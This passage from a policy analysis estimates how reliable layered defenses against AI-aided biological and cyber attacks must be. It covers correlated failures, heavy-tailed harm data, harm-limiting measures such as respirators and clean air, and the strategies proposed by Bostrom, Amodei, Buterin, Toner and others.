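The paper adjusts for this by blending the result for independent layers with the miss rate of the worst layer. For three 90 percent layers and a correlation setting of 0.1, its formula gives a combined reliability of 99.8 percent, while the beta-factor model gives 98.9 percent for a shared fraction of 0.1. The setting would have to be about 0.5 to match the beta-factor result. The formula also has no ceiling, so every added layer brings a large gain. Analysts who take a correlation figure from a study therefore also need to use the formula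 it came from.

### Estimating the shared fraction

Incident records help if investigators note every layer that failed, not only the last one. If police stop a plot at its final stage, for example, all the earlier defenses missed it. But the records cover later layers less well, because when one layer stops an attempt, nobody learns whether the later ones would have stopped it too.

Joint tests fix this by sending the same simulated attack through every layer, even after one has caught it, and recording each result. Researchers found that existing DNA screening tools did not reliably catch a set of difficult sequences, and then patched the gap, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). Testing only one tool could not have shown that others shared the weakness.

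The number to look for is how often one layer misses attacks that another has missed. If a layer misses 10 percent of all attacks but 18 percent of those that got past the other layer, the shared fraction is about a tenth. Estimating that fraction precisely takes a lot of testing. Of a thousand simulated attacks, about 100 would get past a layer that stops 90 percent. If 18 of those also got past the next layer, the 95 percent range for the shared fraction would run from about 1 to 21 percent. Three such layers would then stop between 97.9 and 99.8 percent of attacks, so the test could not show whether they meet the 99.5 percent requirement.

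Testing each layer separately appears to take far fewer tests than testing them together. Thirty tests without a failure support a figure of 90 percent reliability for one layer. With three such layers, multiplying the 10 percent failure rates gives 0.1 percent, or 99.9 percent reliability overall, after only 90 tests. Showing 99.9 percent directly takes about 3,000. The saving of about 2,900 tests depends on the assumption that the layers fail independently.

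For defenses that use AI, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how the models behave relative to each other, then checking that measure against actual failures. Counting providers or model families may overstate how diverse a system is.

### The layered proposals of 2026

The most detailed proposal for biology is an August 2026 RAND report led by Steph Guerra. It lists nine defenses in four classes: limiting access to dangerous information, disrupting the supply of materials, detecting signs of misuse, and deterring attackers. According to ScholarPeer, the report divides attackers into six profiles, from a poorly resourced individual to a state nearly equal to the United States in AI and biology. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly won't stop a state, which is easier to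 deter.

So some attackers would face fewer than all nine defenses on the list. The report focuses on preventing a release and covers only events at least about ten times as bad as COVID-19, far above the 10,000-death threshold for an epidemic in Righetti's estimate. Several of the defenses weaken if the United States acts alone. The hardest take more than four years to build, while open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months.

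Guerra told Axios that the threat calls for a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches". The article, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), gives no figure for the share of attacks the nine defenses would stop together. Neither does *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes an earlier RAND workshop. The workshop's 22 participants did record the dependencies and possible failure modes of their proposals, which an analyst would need to look for shared causes of failure.

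*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) picks out measures to form a strong layered defense, including AI filters, bug bounties and checks of records before DNA synthesis. A priority list helps a government decide what to fund first, but it can't give a value for r. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) also agreed on layers that span AI and biology, but they thought uncertain biological data and tacit knowledge made it hard to measure even how much AI helps an attacker.

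The Belfer Center's August 2026 report comes closest to addressing the case where one tool helps with every step of an attack. It treats AI models, biological design tools and automated laboratories as one interacting system, and recommends federal rules for AI models and automated laboratories that pass capability thresholds separately or in combination. A rule that tested each product alone could miss products that are dangerous only when used together.

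The Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (CGSR, 2026) reported from a workshop that the technologies for a robust defense are now largely available, but nobody has yet built them into one system. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) recommends investing in several of these technologies, including DNA screening that adapts to new threats.

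### Why layers help when the total is unknown

Two layers that each stop 90 percent of attacks together stop at least 90 percent, even if they share every weakness. Adding a layer cannot reduce the total share stopped unless it weakens the others, so a government does not need to know β before adding one.

Layers of defense can also reduce attacks by adding delay and expense. In the earlier examples, one plotter in ten gives up each month and police discover a tenth of the rest, so about 8 percent complete a twelve-month project. A safeguard that adds three months of work cuts that to about 4 percent, even if it stops nobody outright. Righetti assumed that 60 percent of laboratory biologists could afford the equipment for an attack. If extra costs lowered that to 30 percent, the number of capable biologists would halve. The extra plots that police discover count toward r, and the other gains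 count toward s and N.

The RAND report also proposes pooling warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies. Suppose each of three sources independently flags 30 percent of real plotters and 1 percent of innocent people. Among 10 million people, following up every flag from one source would mean clearing 100,000 innocent people. Following up only people flagged by at least two sources would cut that to about 3,000 and still find 22 percent of the plotters. In practice, more innocent people would be flagged by two sources, since a working virologist both asks AI models about viruses and orders DNA.

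Every layer burdens honest users. If three layers each independently refuse 1 percent of legitimate requests, together they refuse about 3 percent. Owens points out that restricting public biological data could slow scientific progress. To address this, Guerra proposes tiered access, which would reserve the most dangerous datasets for legitimate scientists.

Adding a layer can weaken the overall defense if it makes the people running the other layers careless. If a tenth of each layer's failures are shared by all the layers, two layers that each stop 90 percent of attacks stop 98.2 percent together. If adding a third led everyone to relax until each layer stopped only 80 percent, the three together would stop 97.4 percent.

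## Limiting the harm of attacks that get through

No measured defense stops 99.5 percent of attackers who adapt, so a government that relies only on stopping attacks should expect some to succeed. Governments can also reduce the harm that each successful attack does. Expected harm is the number of successful attacks times the average harm of each, so halving either number halves the total. Stopping 90 percent of attacks and preventing 95 percent of the harm from the rest leaves the same expected harm as stopping 99.5 percent and doing nothing else.

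Such measures also lower the reliability required of other defenses if the limit on risk covers only large attacks. Suppose the government in the worked example will accept a 1 percent chance in ten years of an attack that kills more than 10,000 people. If protective measures kept nine in ten successful attacks from killing that many, the other defenses would have to stop 95 percent of attempts instead of 99.5 percent.

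How much these measures help depends on how harm is spread across attacks. Limiting the deaths from the worst attacks could prevent most deaths if a few attacks did most of the killing, but it would prevent none if every attack killed about the same number of people.

### The size of terrorist attacks

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) covers 9,101 deadly attacks from 1968 to the middle of 2006. The average attack killed about four people, but the attack on New York on September 11, 2001, killed 2,749, or 7 percent of all the deaths.

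Statisticians call a pattern like this *heavy-tailed*. One common form is the power law, in which the chance that an attack kills at least x people is

(m / x)^a

Here m is the size of the smallest attack that fits the pattern, and a is the tail exponent. With an exponent of 1.4, attacks ten times as deadly are about 25 times as rare. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail, and with an exponent of 0.7 they are only five times as rare. Clauset and colleagues give an exponent of 2.38 for deaths, but it describes the chance of exactly x deaths, so the tail exponent is one less, 1.38.

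Human height does not follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues calculate that if Americans' heights did, with the same average as they actually have, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) tested whether September 11 was a freak event. They removed it from a record of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007, fitted a curve to the attacks that had killed at least ten people, and calculated the chance that such a record would include an attack as deadly as September 11. They repeated this on thousands of random resamples of the record to see how much the estimate varied.

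Clauset and Woodard estimated the chance of an attack as deadly as September 11 at 11 percent using a log-normal curve and 30 percent using a power law, or 35 percent when the data also determined where the power law's tail began. They concluded that these chances were too high to treat the attack as a fluke. For 2012 to 2021, they forecast a 19 to 46 percent chance of another attack that size if the number of deadly attacks stayed at about 2,000 a year. No single attack in those years is known to have killed that many people, which was the more likely outcome under their forecast.

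The journal printed several critical replies. One of them, Mohler's (2013) *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, looked at explosives, the weapon that Clauset and Woodard thought most likely to have produced an attack that size. Their fitted curve matched medium-sized bombings better than the 40 or 50 deadliest. When Mohler fitted a separate curve to the deadliest bombings, the estimate for explosives fell from 37 percent to about 4 percent. The second curve was fitted to 43 attacks, and Mohler chose its starting point by eye, so the 4 percent estimate is no more reliable than the 37 percent one.

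Schoenberg (2013), in a reply with the same title, suggested a curve that drops off faster for the largest attacks, as some earthquake records do, and thought it might show that September 11 was an outlier after all. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in a third reply with that title, tested the method on artificial data with a known right answer. In two of six setups, ranges that should have contained the answer 90 percent of the time contained it only 64 and 71 percent of the time. According to Paddock's (2013) *Editorial*, other critics doubted that deaths are a useful measure of an attack's impact.

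The criticism makes precise forecasts less reliable, but nobody in the exchange disputed that a few attacks account for a large share of the deaths. A more important limit is that nearly all the data come from bombs and guns, whose death tolls depend on how many people are nearby. Clauset and colleagues found a much heavier tail for chemical and biological attacks, with an exponent of about 0.5 for deaths and injuries combined. But they had only 19 such attacks, and they think the casualty figure for the largest, the Tokyo subway attack, is too high.

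### Epidemics and cyberattacks

A contagious disease can keep killing long after the attacker stops, so past epidemics are a better guide than past bombings to how deadly the worst biological attacks could be. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) examined deaths in major epidemics over about 2,500 years and called their distribution "extremely fat-tailed".

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalyzed their 72 epidemics. A power law with an exponent of only 0.34 fitted the data, but a log-normal curve, which has a thinner tail, fitted just as well. He also pointed out that the record is patchy, with only one epidemic, the Black Death, between 735 and 1485.

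The choice of curve matters because a power law with an exponent of 1 or less has an infinite average, so the average of a real record keeps rising as the record gets longer and includes larger events. An epidemic cannot kill more people than exist, so the true average is finite, but it depends heavily on the worst case.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, studied a larger set, 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They measured intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population, and found a tail exponent of 0.71. If epidemics keep appearing at the recent rate, they expect one as intense as the 1918 influenza about every 400 years. They left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, so the exponent describes epidemics that people had few means of limiting.

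Studies of cyberattacks mostly find heavy tails too, though they measure different kinds of loss. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, compared 24 catastrophes that each cost at least $1 billion with smaller events from insurance claims. Events ten times as large were five to seven times as rare, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.7 to 0.85. They estimate that an event 100 times as large as the largest of 2020–2024 should happen about every 206 years and cost $100 billion to $250 billion. If AI made attacks ten times as frequent and their sizes followed the same pattern, the interval would shrink to about 21 years.

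Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022) disagree in part. In *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, they analyzed complaints to the French gendarmerie and found that losses had a heavy tail but a finite average. The gendarmerie mostly polices small towns and the countryside, so its files may be missing the largest companies' losses. The IMF, which drew on a wider set of companies, reported in 2024 that most direct losses were around $0.5 million but that the risk of losses of at least $2.5 billion had grown.

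| Kind of harm | Tail exponent | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in terrorist attacks | 1.4 | Clauset and colleagues |
| Deaths and injuries in 19 chemical and biological attacks | 0.5 | Clauset and colleagues |
| Deaths in 72 epidemics, if a power law applies | 0.34 | Corral |
| Intensity of epidemics, 1600–1945 | 0.7 | Marani and colleagues |
| Cost of large cyber events | 0.7–0.85 | Henderson and colleagues |

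Two other studies support the cyber figures. The review *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, and *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) reports an exponent of 0.7 for the number of personal records stolen per breach.

Maillart and Sornette also worked out that when the exponent is below 1, total losses grow faster than the number of breaches, because more breaches bring larger worst cases as well as more cases. With an exponent of 0.7, ten times as many breaches lead to about 27 times as many stolen records. The same arithmetic would apply to epidemics if more people became able to start them.

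### What a cap is worth

Suppose attacks follow a power law, and some measure stops any attack from doing more harm than a cap C. An attack that would have done more harm now does exactly C. The share of expected harm that the cap removes takes three steps to calculate:

1. The chance that an attack would pass the cap is (m / C)^a.
2. Attacks that pass it do so by an average of C / (a − 1). Multiplying this by the chance in step 1 gives the average harm removed per attack.
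3. Without a cap, the average harm per attack is a × m / (a − 1). Dividing the result of step 2 by this gives the share removed, (m / C)^(a − 1) / a.

A cap at 100 times the size of the smallest attack removes 0.01^0.4 / 1.4, or about 11 percent, of the average deaths per attack if the exponent is 1.4. If the exponent is 1.1, it removes 0.01^0.1 / 1.1, or about 57 percent. If the smallest attack kills ten people, the cap is 1,000 deaths. It lowers the average from 35 deaths to 31 with an exponent of 1.4, and from 110 to 47 with an exponent of 1.1.

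The formula doesn't work for exponents of 1 or less, because the average in step 3 is infinite. A calculation is still possible if harm has a natural upper limit, as in the last row of the table, which covers epidemics that kill between 10,000 and eight billion people.

| Tail exponent | Attacks that would pass 100 times the minimum | Expected harm removed by a cap at 100 times | Expected harm removed by a cap at 10 times |
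|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1 in 630 | 11% | 28% |
| 1.1 | 1 in 160 | 57% | 72% |
| 0.7, with a ceiling | 1 in 25 | 94% | 98% |

Caps therefore help most where the tail is heaviest. For attacks like past bombings, the cap at 100 times the minimum would save as many lives as police would by stopping one more attack in nine. For epidemics, it would save as many as they would by stopping 94 percent of attacks.

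A cap also slows the growth of total harm as attacks become more common. With an exponent of 0.7, ten times as many attacks do roughly 27 times as much harm without a cap, but only about ten times as much once a cap applies.

The dispute over which curve fits epidemic death tolls makes little difference here. With Corral's fitted log-normal values and the same ceiling of eight billion deaths, holding every epidemic to one million deaths would still cut expected deaths by about 98 percent.

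Real measures are less reliable than a cap. If the measure in the last row failed completely in one epidemic out of ten, it would prevent 85 percent of expected deaths instead of 94 percent. It would prevent fewer if it tended to fail in the worst epidemics.

### Detection, respirators and clean air

Esvelt thinks the vaccines and drugs that most pandemic plans rely on will arrive too late against a deliberate release. Scientists can design a vaccine within a day of reading a virus's genetic sequence, but testing, making and distributing it takes much longer. American and G7 plans call for a vaccine within 100 days, but the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus infected a quarter of the United States within 100 days of the first sequence. Esvelt therefore wants countries to prevent infection by physical means, which would work against almost any airborne germ.

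The first requirement is to notice the outbreak. Hospitals usually test for diseases they already suspect, whereas untargeted sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample and can reveal a new pathogen. Early notice matters because outbreaks can grow exponentially. An outbreak that begins with 100 infections and doubles every three days reaches 3,200 after 15 days and 3.3 million after 45.

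The second is protective equipment for the people who keep a country running. Esvelt calculates that food, water, energy and law enforcement employ 4.6 percent of the American population, and that adding health care and critical manufacturing brings the total to just over 10 percent. If those people can work safely, others can stay at home and still have food, water and electricity. The equipment then prevents deaths among the workers and the deaths that would follow if supplies stopped.

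Esvelt wants battery-powered respirators that people would be willing to wear all day. He said in 2022 that nobody had yet developed one at a reasonable cost. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND study by Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), instead recommends stockpiling simpler, reusable rubber half-masks that also filter the air a wearer breathes out. If each mask let through 1 percent of particles in each direction, only one particle in 10,000 would pass from one wearer to another.

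The third measure is cleaner indoor air. Patel and colleagues recommend giving every vital workplace enough air-cleaning equipment to provide the equivalent of 2.5 complete air changes per hour. Esvelt favors ultraviolet light at wavelengths of 200 to 230 nanometers, which hardly penetrates skin or eyes but destroys about 90 percent of airborne germs at a small dose. As of 2022, however, nobody had tested how much the lamps reduce the spread of disease among people, and Esvelt doubted that the lamps available then could contain a virus as contagious as measles.

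Cleaner air can prevent many infections even when it doesn't stop an epidemic. If each infected person infects three others, one case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If cleaner air halves transmission, the epidemic still grows, but the tenth round has about 58 new cases, roughly a thousandth as many.

Amodei doubts that people can respond to a pathogen fast enough. As the omicron figures show, this is a strong objection to relying on vaccines, but it is much weaker against equipment that is already in place. A lamp or air filter in an office works from the first day of an outbreak, before anybody knows there is one. Workers can use respirators kept in their lockers as soon as they are warned, but drivers must first deliver those stored in a distant warehouse. Equipment therefore answers Amodei's objection only if governments put it where people will use it.

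### Separated networks and tested backups

Companies face a similar choice between keeping attackers out, which Dacorogna and colleagues call security, and limiting what attackers can do once inside, which they call resilience. They argue that no system connected to the internet can be completely safe, so every organization has to decide how to divide its money between the two.

Separating networks limits how far an intruder can go. If a company divides its computers into ten equal parts that each require a separate break-in, an attacker who gets into one part can damage only a tenth of the computers. The barriers must hold, and the company must trust them enough to keep the other parts running. In 2021, criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline itself as a precaution, and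 filling stations ran out of fuel.

Backups limit how long the damage lasts, but only if the attacker can't reach them and someone has checked that they work. In 2017 the NotPetya malware wiped tens of thousands of computers at the shipping company Maersk and destroyed every connected copy of the directory that controlled access to the company's network. Maersk recovered the directory from one machine in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline. A company that regularly rebuilds its systems from disconnected copies doesn't have to depend on such an accident.

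### Where caps fail

**Simultaneous releases** give defenders less time and leave no unaffected region to send help. If cases double every three days, an outbreak that starts in a dozen places is almost four doublings, or about 11 days, ahead of one that starts in a single place. Releasing several different viruses would be worse because each would need its own vaccine, but enough respirators and air filters would work against all of them. Esvelt wrote in 2022 that even the best-prepared countries lacked protective equipment for most key workers.

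Simultaneous cyberattacks cause the same difficulty. Network barriers within one company don't help if an attack disables a cloud service that thousands of companies depend on, and those companies may all need the same repair specialists in the same week. The IMF warned in May 2026 that extreme losses from cyberattacks could disrupt wider financial markets, according to Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats* (2026). The Tribune's *IMF warns AI driven cyber threats could destabilize global financial markets* adds that advanced AI makes attackers more likely to hit widely used systems at the same time.

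**Slow, hidden infections** can spread widely before anyone is sick enough to trigger a response. Esvelt cites HIV, which spread for years before doctors recognized it, as an example of how much harm a pathogen can do unnoticed. Patel and colleagues consider an airborne pathogen that infects most people before anyone shows symptoms. They recommend sequencing wastewater from aircraft at ten major international airports every day, as well as nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers.

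If the volunteers were a random sample, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one was infected by the time about 100,000 Americans, or three in 10,000, were. Detecting the outbreak then would be early enough to protect nearly everybody else. But a swab can miss an infection, and officials would have to act on an unfamiliar genetic sequence found in people who felt well. Lamps and filters don't depend on that decision, which is Esvelt's main reason for wanting them in ordinary buildings.

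Patel and colleagues also describe a third scenario, in which the pathogen multiplies and persists in the environment, so staying at home would no longer be safe. They propose fully enclosed suits and shelters with filtered air, but recommend only building prototypes and answering basic questions about how well they would work.

Defenses probably fail most often because **nobody buys them**. The RAND study assumes a nearly ideal response, with fast officials and a cooperative public, because its purpose is to test whether physical defenses could work at all. It concludes that they plausibly could, at a price one government could afford. Equipping a tenth of Americans with respirators at an assumed $50 each would cost about $1.7 billion. That is small compared with a defense budget, but the government has to spend it before an attack that may never come, and replace the respirators as they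 age.

People may be more willing to pay for clean air because it also prevents colds and influenza. Esvelt cites an estimate that common infections cost the American economy about $2,000 per worker in 2017, and he hopes employers will install lamps to reduce that cost. At 2022 prices, lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square meters. If ten people work in an office of that size, the lamps would have to prevent between half and all of the losses to pay for themselves, but workers catch many of their infections elsewhere. Until the lamps get much cheaper, most employers would need a subsidy or a legal requirement to install them.

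An estimate of how much a measure limits harm should include the chance that it will be in place when an attack comes. If a stockpile would cut deaths by 90 percent but has only a one in three chance of existing at the time, it cuts expected deaths by 30 percent.

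## Which assumptions support which strategy

The choice between strategies depends mainly on x, the number of successful attacks to expect over the chosen period if nobody adds defenses. With no existing defenses, x is N × q × k × s × T. Where police and other safeguards already stop some attacks, as in Righetti's estimate, x counts only the attacks that still get through. To keep the chance of any successful attack to 1 percent or less, added defenses can miss at most about 0.01/x of these attacks.

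| x | A case with roughly this value | Required reliability | What each of three independent layers must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Righetti's epidemics with AI coaching, over ten years | 90% | 54% |
| 10 | The same, if a hundred times as many people tried | 99.9% | 90% |
| 1,000 | Bostrom's "easy nukes" | 99.999% | 98% |

When x is about 0.1, ordinary improvements may be enough, since three independent measures would each have to stop only a little over half of attackers. When x is about 10, each of the three has to stop 90 percent, which is about the best anyone has measured against attackers who adapt. The three measures must also almost never fail together.

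When x is about 1,000, testers would need about 300,000 independent tests without a failure to prove that defenses were reliable enough. A government would first have to lower x by reducing the number of capable people or the harm each attack does. Suppose it cut the number of capable people, N, to a hundredth, and measures that limit harm kept nine in ten successful attacks below the size the limit covers. Then x would fall from 1,000 to 1, and the remaining defenses would have to stop 99 percent of attacks.

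The rate of intent is too uncertain for anyone to say with confidence which row describes the next decade. People who favor different strategies in effect assume different values of x, mostly without giving a number.

### Policing that almost never fails

Bostrom's proposals make most sense when x is very high. If one person in a million tried to destroy a city once in a fifty-year adult life, there would be about 1,600 attempts per decade. If every attempt would succeed unless stopped, defenses would have to stop 99.9994 percent of them to meet the 1 percent limit. Even if the world accepted losing one city per decade, defenses would have to stop 99.94 percent.

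Bostrom argues that stabilizing such a world would take preventive policing of "extremely high reliability". In a possible system he describes, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI programs interpret the recordings as they arrive, and officers check anything suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1 percent of global output.

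He also wants stronger global governance, because one state that refused to monitor its citizens could endanger all the others. The arithmetic supports him, since even with perfect policing everywhere else, the states that refused could have only about 50,000 inhabitants in total before the risk passed 1 percent.

But no country has shown that surveillance can be this reliable, and American police foil only about 64 percent of mass-casualty plots. False alarms are also a problem. Bostrom expects that, after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would be 800,000 innocent people, so the system could wrongly flag at most one person in 10,000.

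The greatest danger is abuse. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never lose power. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these risks. Amodei thinks misuse of AI by governments and other powerful actors is probably more worrying than misuse by individuals. He warns that AI could read a country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government.

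Waiting for proof of the danger doesn't solve the problem either, Bostrom points out, because a surveillance system would take years to build and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. He suggests building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but concedes that even this would make oppression more likely. The case for taking that risk is much weaker if x is 0.1, since perfect surveillance would remove only a 10 percent chance of an attack per decade.

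### Safeguards on AI models

Amodei expects limited help from biological defenses for now, so in January 2026 he called preventive safeguards "our main line of defense". At first he wanted the law mainly to require transparency, with stricter rules if the evidence of danger grew. By June he wanted mandatory testing for risks including cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November he proposed a law that would also require audits, place outside evaluators inside AI companies and limit the pace of development. He believes people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

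Safeguards on AI can remove only the risk that AI adds. In Righetti's model, AI coaching raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.05 percent. Perfect safeguards on every model would return it to 0.15 percent, an 86 percent cut, but the limit requires a 90 percent cut. Safeguards that removed nine tenths of the added risk would cut the total by 77 percent. So even at a low x, Amodei's main line of defense must be combined with other defenses, such as screening of DNA orders, which he also supports.

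His strategy works best if nearly all attackers depend on AI and every model they could use has good safeguards. The first condition is plausible for novices, but the second is implausible because attackers can use open-weight models and companies may, as Amodei fears, drop costly safeguards to compete.

This is why he wants governments to act, including together with rival governments. He is generally skeptical of international cooperation on AI but sees some hope for biological weapons, since "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". That is a good reason to expect some states to sign an agreement, but an agreement would not recall models that people had already downloaded.

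The safeguards' reliability is also unproven. In January Amodei called Anthropic's classifiers highly robust even against sophisticated attacks. By November he no longer thought them good enough for more capable models, which shows how quickly a safeguard can become inadequate.

### Defenses that protect everybody

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, argues for speeding up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he sums up his preference as "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". He thinks central authorities are often the source of the danger, and cites government-funded virus research, which he says may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

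He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, rapid testing threefold and stronger immune defenses 1.5-fold. Together these would cut it 18-fold, within his overall range of 10 to 20, and he thinks that would stop even measles from spreading. But one measles case infects about 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity, so a tenfold cut, the low end of his range, would not be enough.

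Buterin's approach depends least on q. If a disease cannot spread, a thousand releases cause a thousand small clusters of cases instead of epidemics. But the same protection applies to every release, so a pathogen that gets past it once can probably do so everywhere.

The protection also has to be nearly universal. Suppose the measures cut transmission 18-fold in the places that have them and do nothing elsewhere. If half of all infections would otherwise happen in protected places, total transmission falls only by a factor of 1.9. To stop a virus that each infected person passes to three others, the protected places would have to account for about 71 percent of infections, or about 99 percent for a virus as contagious as measles.

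Buterin concedes that his argument is weaker if dangerous AI arrives soon, and that many of these measures may be unrealistic on a short timeline. One commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* objected that even COVID-19 had not led to massive investment in such defenses.

In case time runs short, Buterin first suggests legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks, to give them a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. He would apply this only to industrial hardware, to avoid kill switches in people's laptops, so it would slow the development of new models but not disable small ones that people already run at home.

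### Preparing before the capability spreads

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, agrees that there are enough malicious people to expect attempts, but she doubts that governments can keep dangerous AI from them indefinitely. She points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls quickly. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb required less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

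She wants governments to use the delay, which she calls an *adaptation buffer*, to stockpile protective equipment, screen purchases and prepare hospitals and power companies for attacks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise urges governments to reduce the harm from AI that does spread, as well as trying to limit the spread.

The length of the delay depends on whether attackers use a gaming chip or rent more powerful hardware. Toner writes that it often takes only a couple of years before a good gaming chip can do a task that once required a world-class computing cluster. But an attacker who rents hardware only has to wait for somebody to release the weights, which takes months. Forecasting a capability before any company has built it can add to this time.

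To estimate what the delay is worth, suppose a defense program takes four years, its protection grows steadily until it stops 90 percent of attacks, and one attack a year would succeed without it.

| Head start before the capability spreads | Successful attacks expected before the program is complete | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 82% |
| 18 months | 0.95 | 61% |

If attacks were a hundred times rarer, the chances would be about 1.7 and 0.95 percent. A delay of months therefore helps when x is low, but it cannot by itself protect a country when x is high. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, especially if AI advances very fast, and she supports limited efforts to lengthen it. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities would be very valuable, mainly for keeping AI under control. Defenders could use the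 time too.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton put less weight on delay. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. They argue that keeping AI from spreading for longer would take ever more intrusive controls on research and publication. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

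They point out that free automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale that no person could, and that defenders learned to use them. For biology, they want better screening of orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and trusted experts who test these barriers. Their case is stronger for software than for biology because a developer can repair a flaw for all users at once, while nobody can repair people's immune systems that way.

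Kapoor and Narayanan's strategy works if x is near 0.1 and attackers still need materials, equipment and skill that AI can't supply. Three independent measures that each stopped 54 percent of attackers would then meet the 1 percent limit. If x were 10, the same measures would let through one attack per decade on average, and the chance of at least one would be 63 percent. Kapoor and Narayanan give no figure for the rate of intent, so their essay gives no basis for ruling out an x of 10.

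Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has a poor record of funding resilience, partly because many agencies have to work together. If each of the three measures had only a two in three chance of being in place, the risk at x = 0.1 would rise from 1 percent to about 2.6 percent.

### How the tolerated risk changes the answer

A 10 percent limit allows about ten times as many failures as a 1 percent limit, so it lowers the requirement by one nine.

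| x | 0.1% limit | 1% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 90% | No added defenses |
| 10 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.9999% | 99.999% | 99.99% |

The acceptable level of risk can change which strategy works. Suppose a government faces 10 attacks and has four layers of defense. Each layer stops 90 percent of attacks, and a tenth of the attacks it misses get past every other layer too. Together the layers stop 99.0 percent of attacks, which keeps the chance that any attack succeeds below 10 percent. Adding more such layers could not bring that chance below 1 percent, because the shared failures would still let through 1 percent of attacks.

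The right limit depends on how bad an attack would be and on what prevention costs. If an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average, a 1 percent chance per decade means about 2,500 expected deaths a year, and a 10 percent chance means about 26,000. Over a century, a 1 percent chance per decade adds up to a 10 percent chance of at least one attack, and a 10 percent chance per decade adds up to 65 percent.

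Bostrom judges the danger by asking whether the harm would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. This test is sensible, but two people who agree on x can still choose different strategies because they disagree about how much harm is enough. An advocate of surveillance can make it look necessary by setting that threshold very low, and an opponent of all new rules can make them look pointless by setting it high.

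### A checklist for judging an estimate

1. **Attack and limit.** Find out which attack the estimate covers, how many deaths or how much damage count as success, and over how many years the limit applies.
2. **Matching groups.** Check that N and q describe the same people. A rate for trained biologists does not apply to everybody with a chatbot.
3. **Double counting.** Look for a failure that lowers the risk twice, such as a hopeless plot that counts toward both s and r.
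4. **Source of q.** Prefer counts of past attacks to opinion polls, then see whether the recommendation survives a rate ten times higher or lower.
5. **Growth.** Check whether N stays fixed for the whole period, and what happens if a new model or discovery raises it suddenly.
6. **Averages.** Compare the limit with the mean risk, and be wary of medians, most likely values and products of upper bounds.
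7. **Past record.** Calculate how many attacks the same inputs would have predicted for the last twenty years.
8. **Tests of r.** Ask whether the testers could change their methods and try again, and how many of their tests were truly independent.
9. **Shared failures.** Name one event that would disable several of the defenses at once, such as the release of an open-weight model.
10. **Availability.** Multiply the benefit of any proposed defense by the chance that somebody will have paid for it and installed it in time.
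11. **Side effects.** Add the harm that the strategy could do, including false arrests, lost research and abuse of power.
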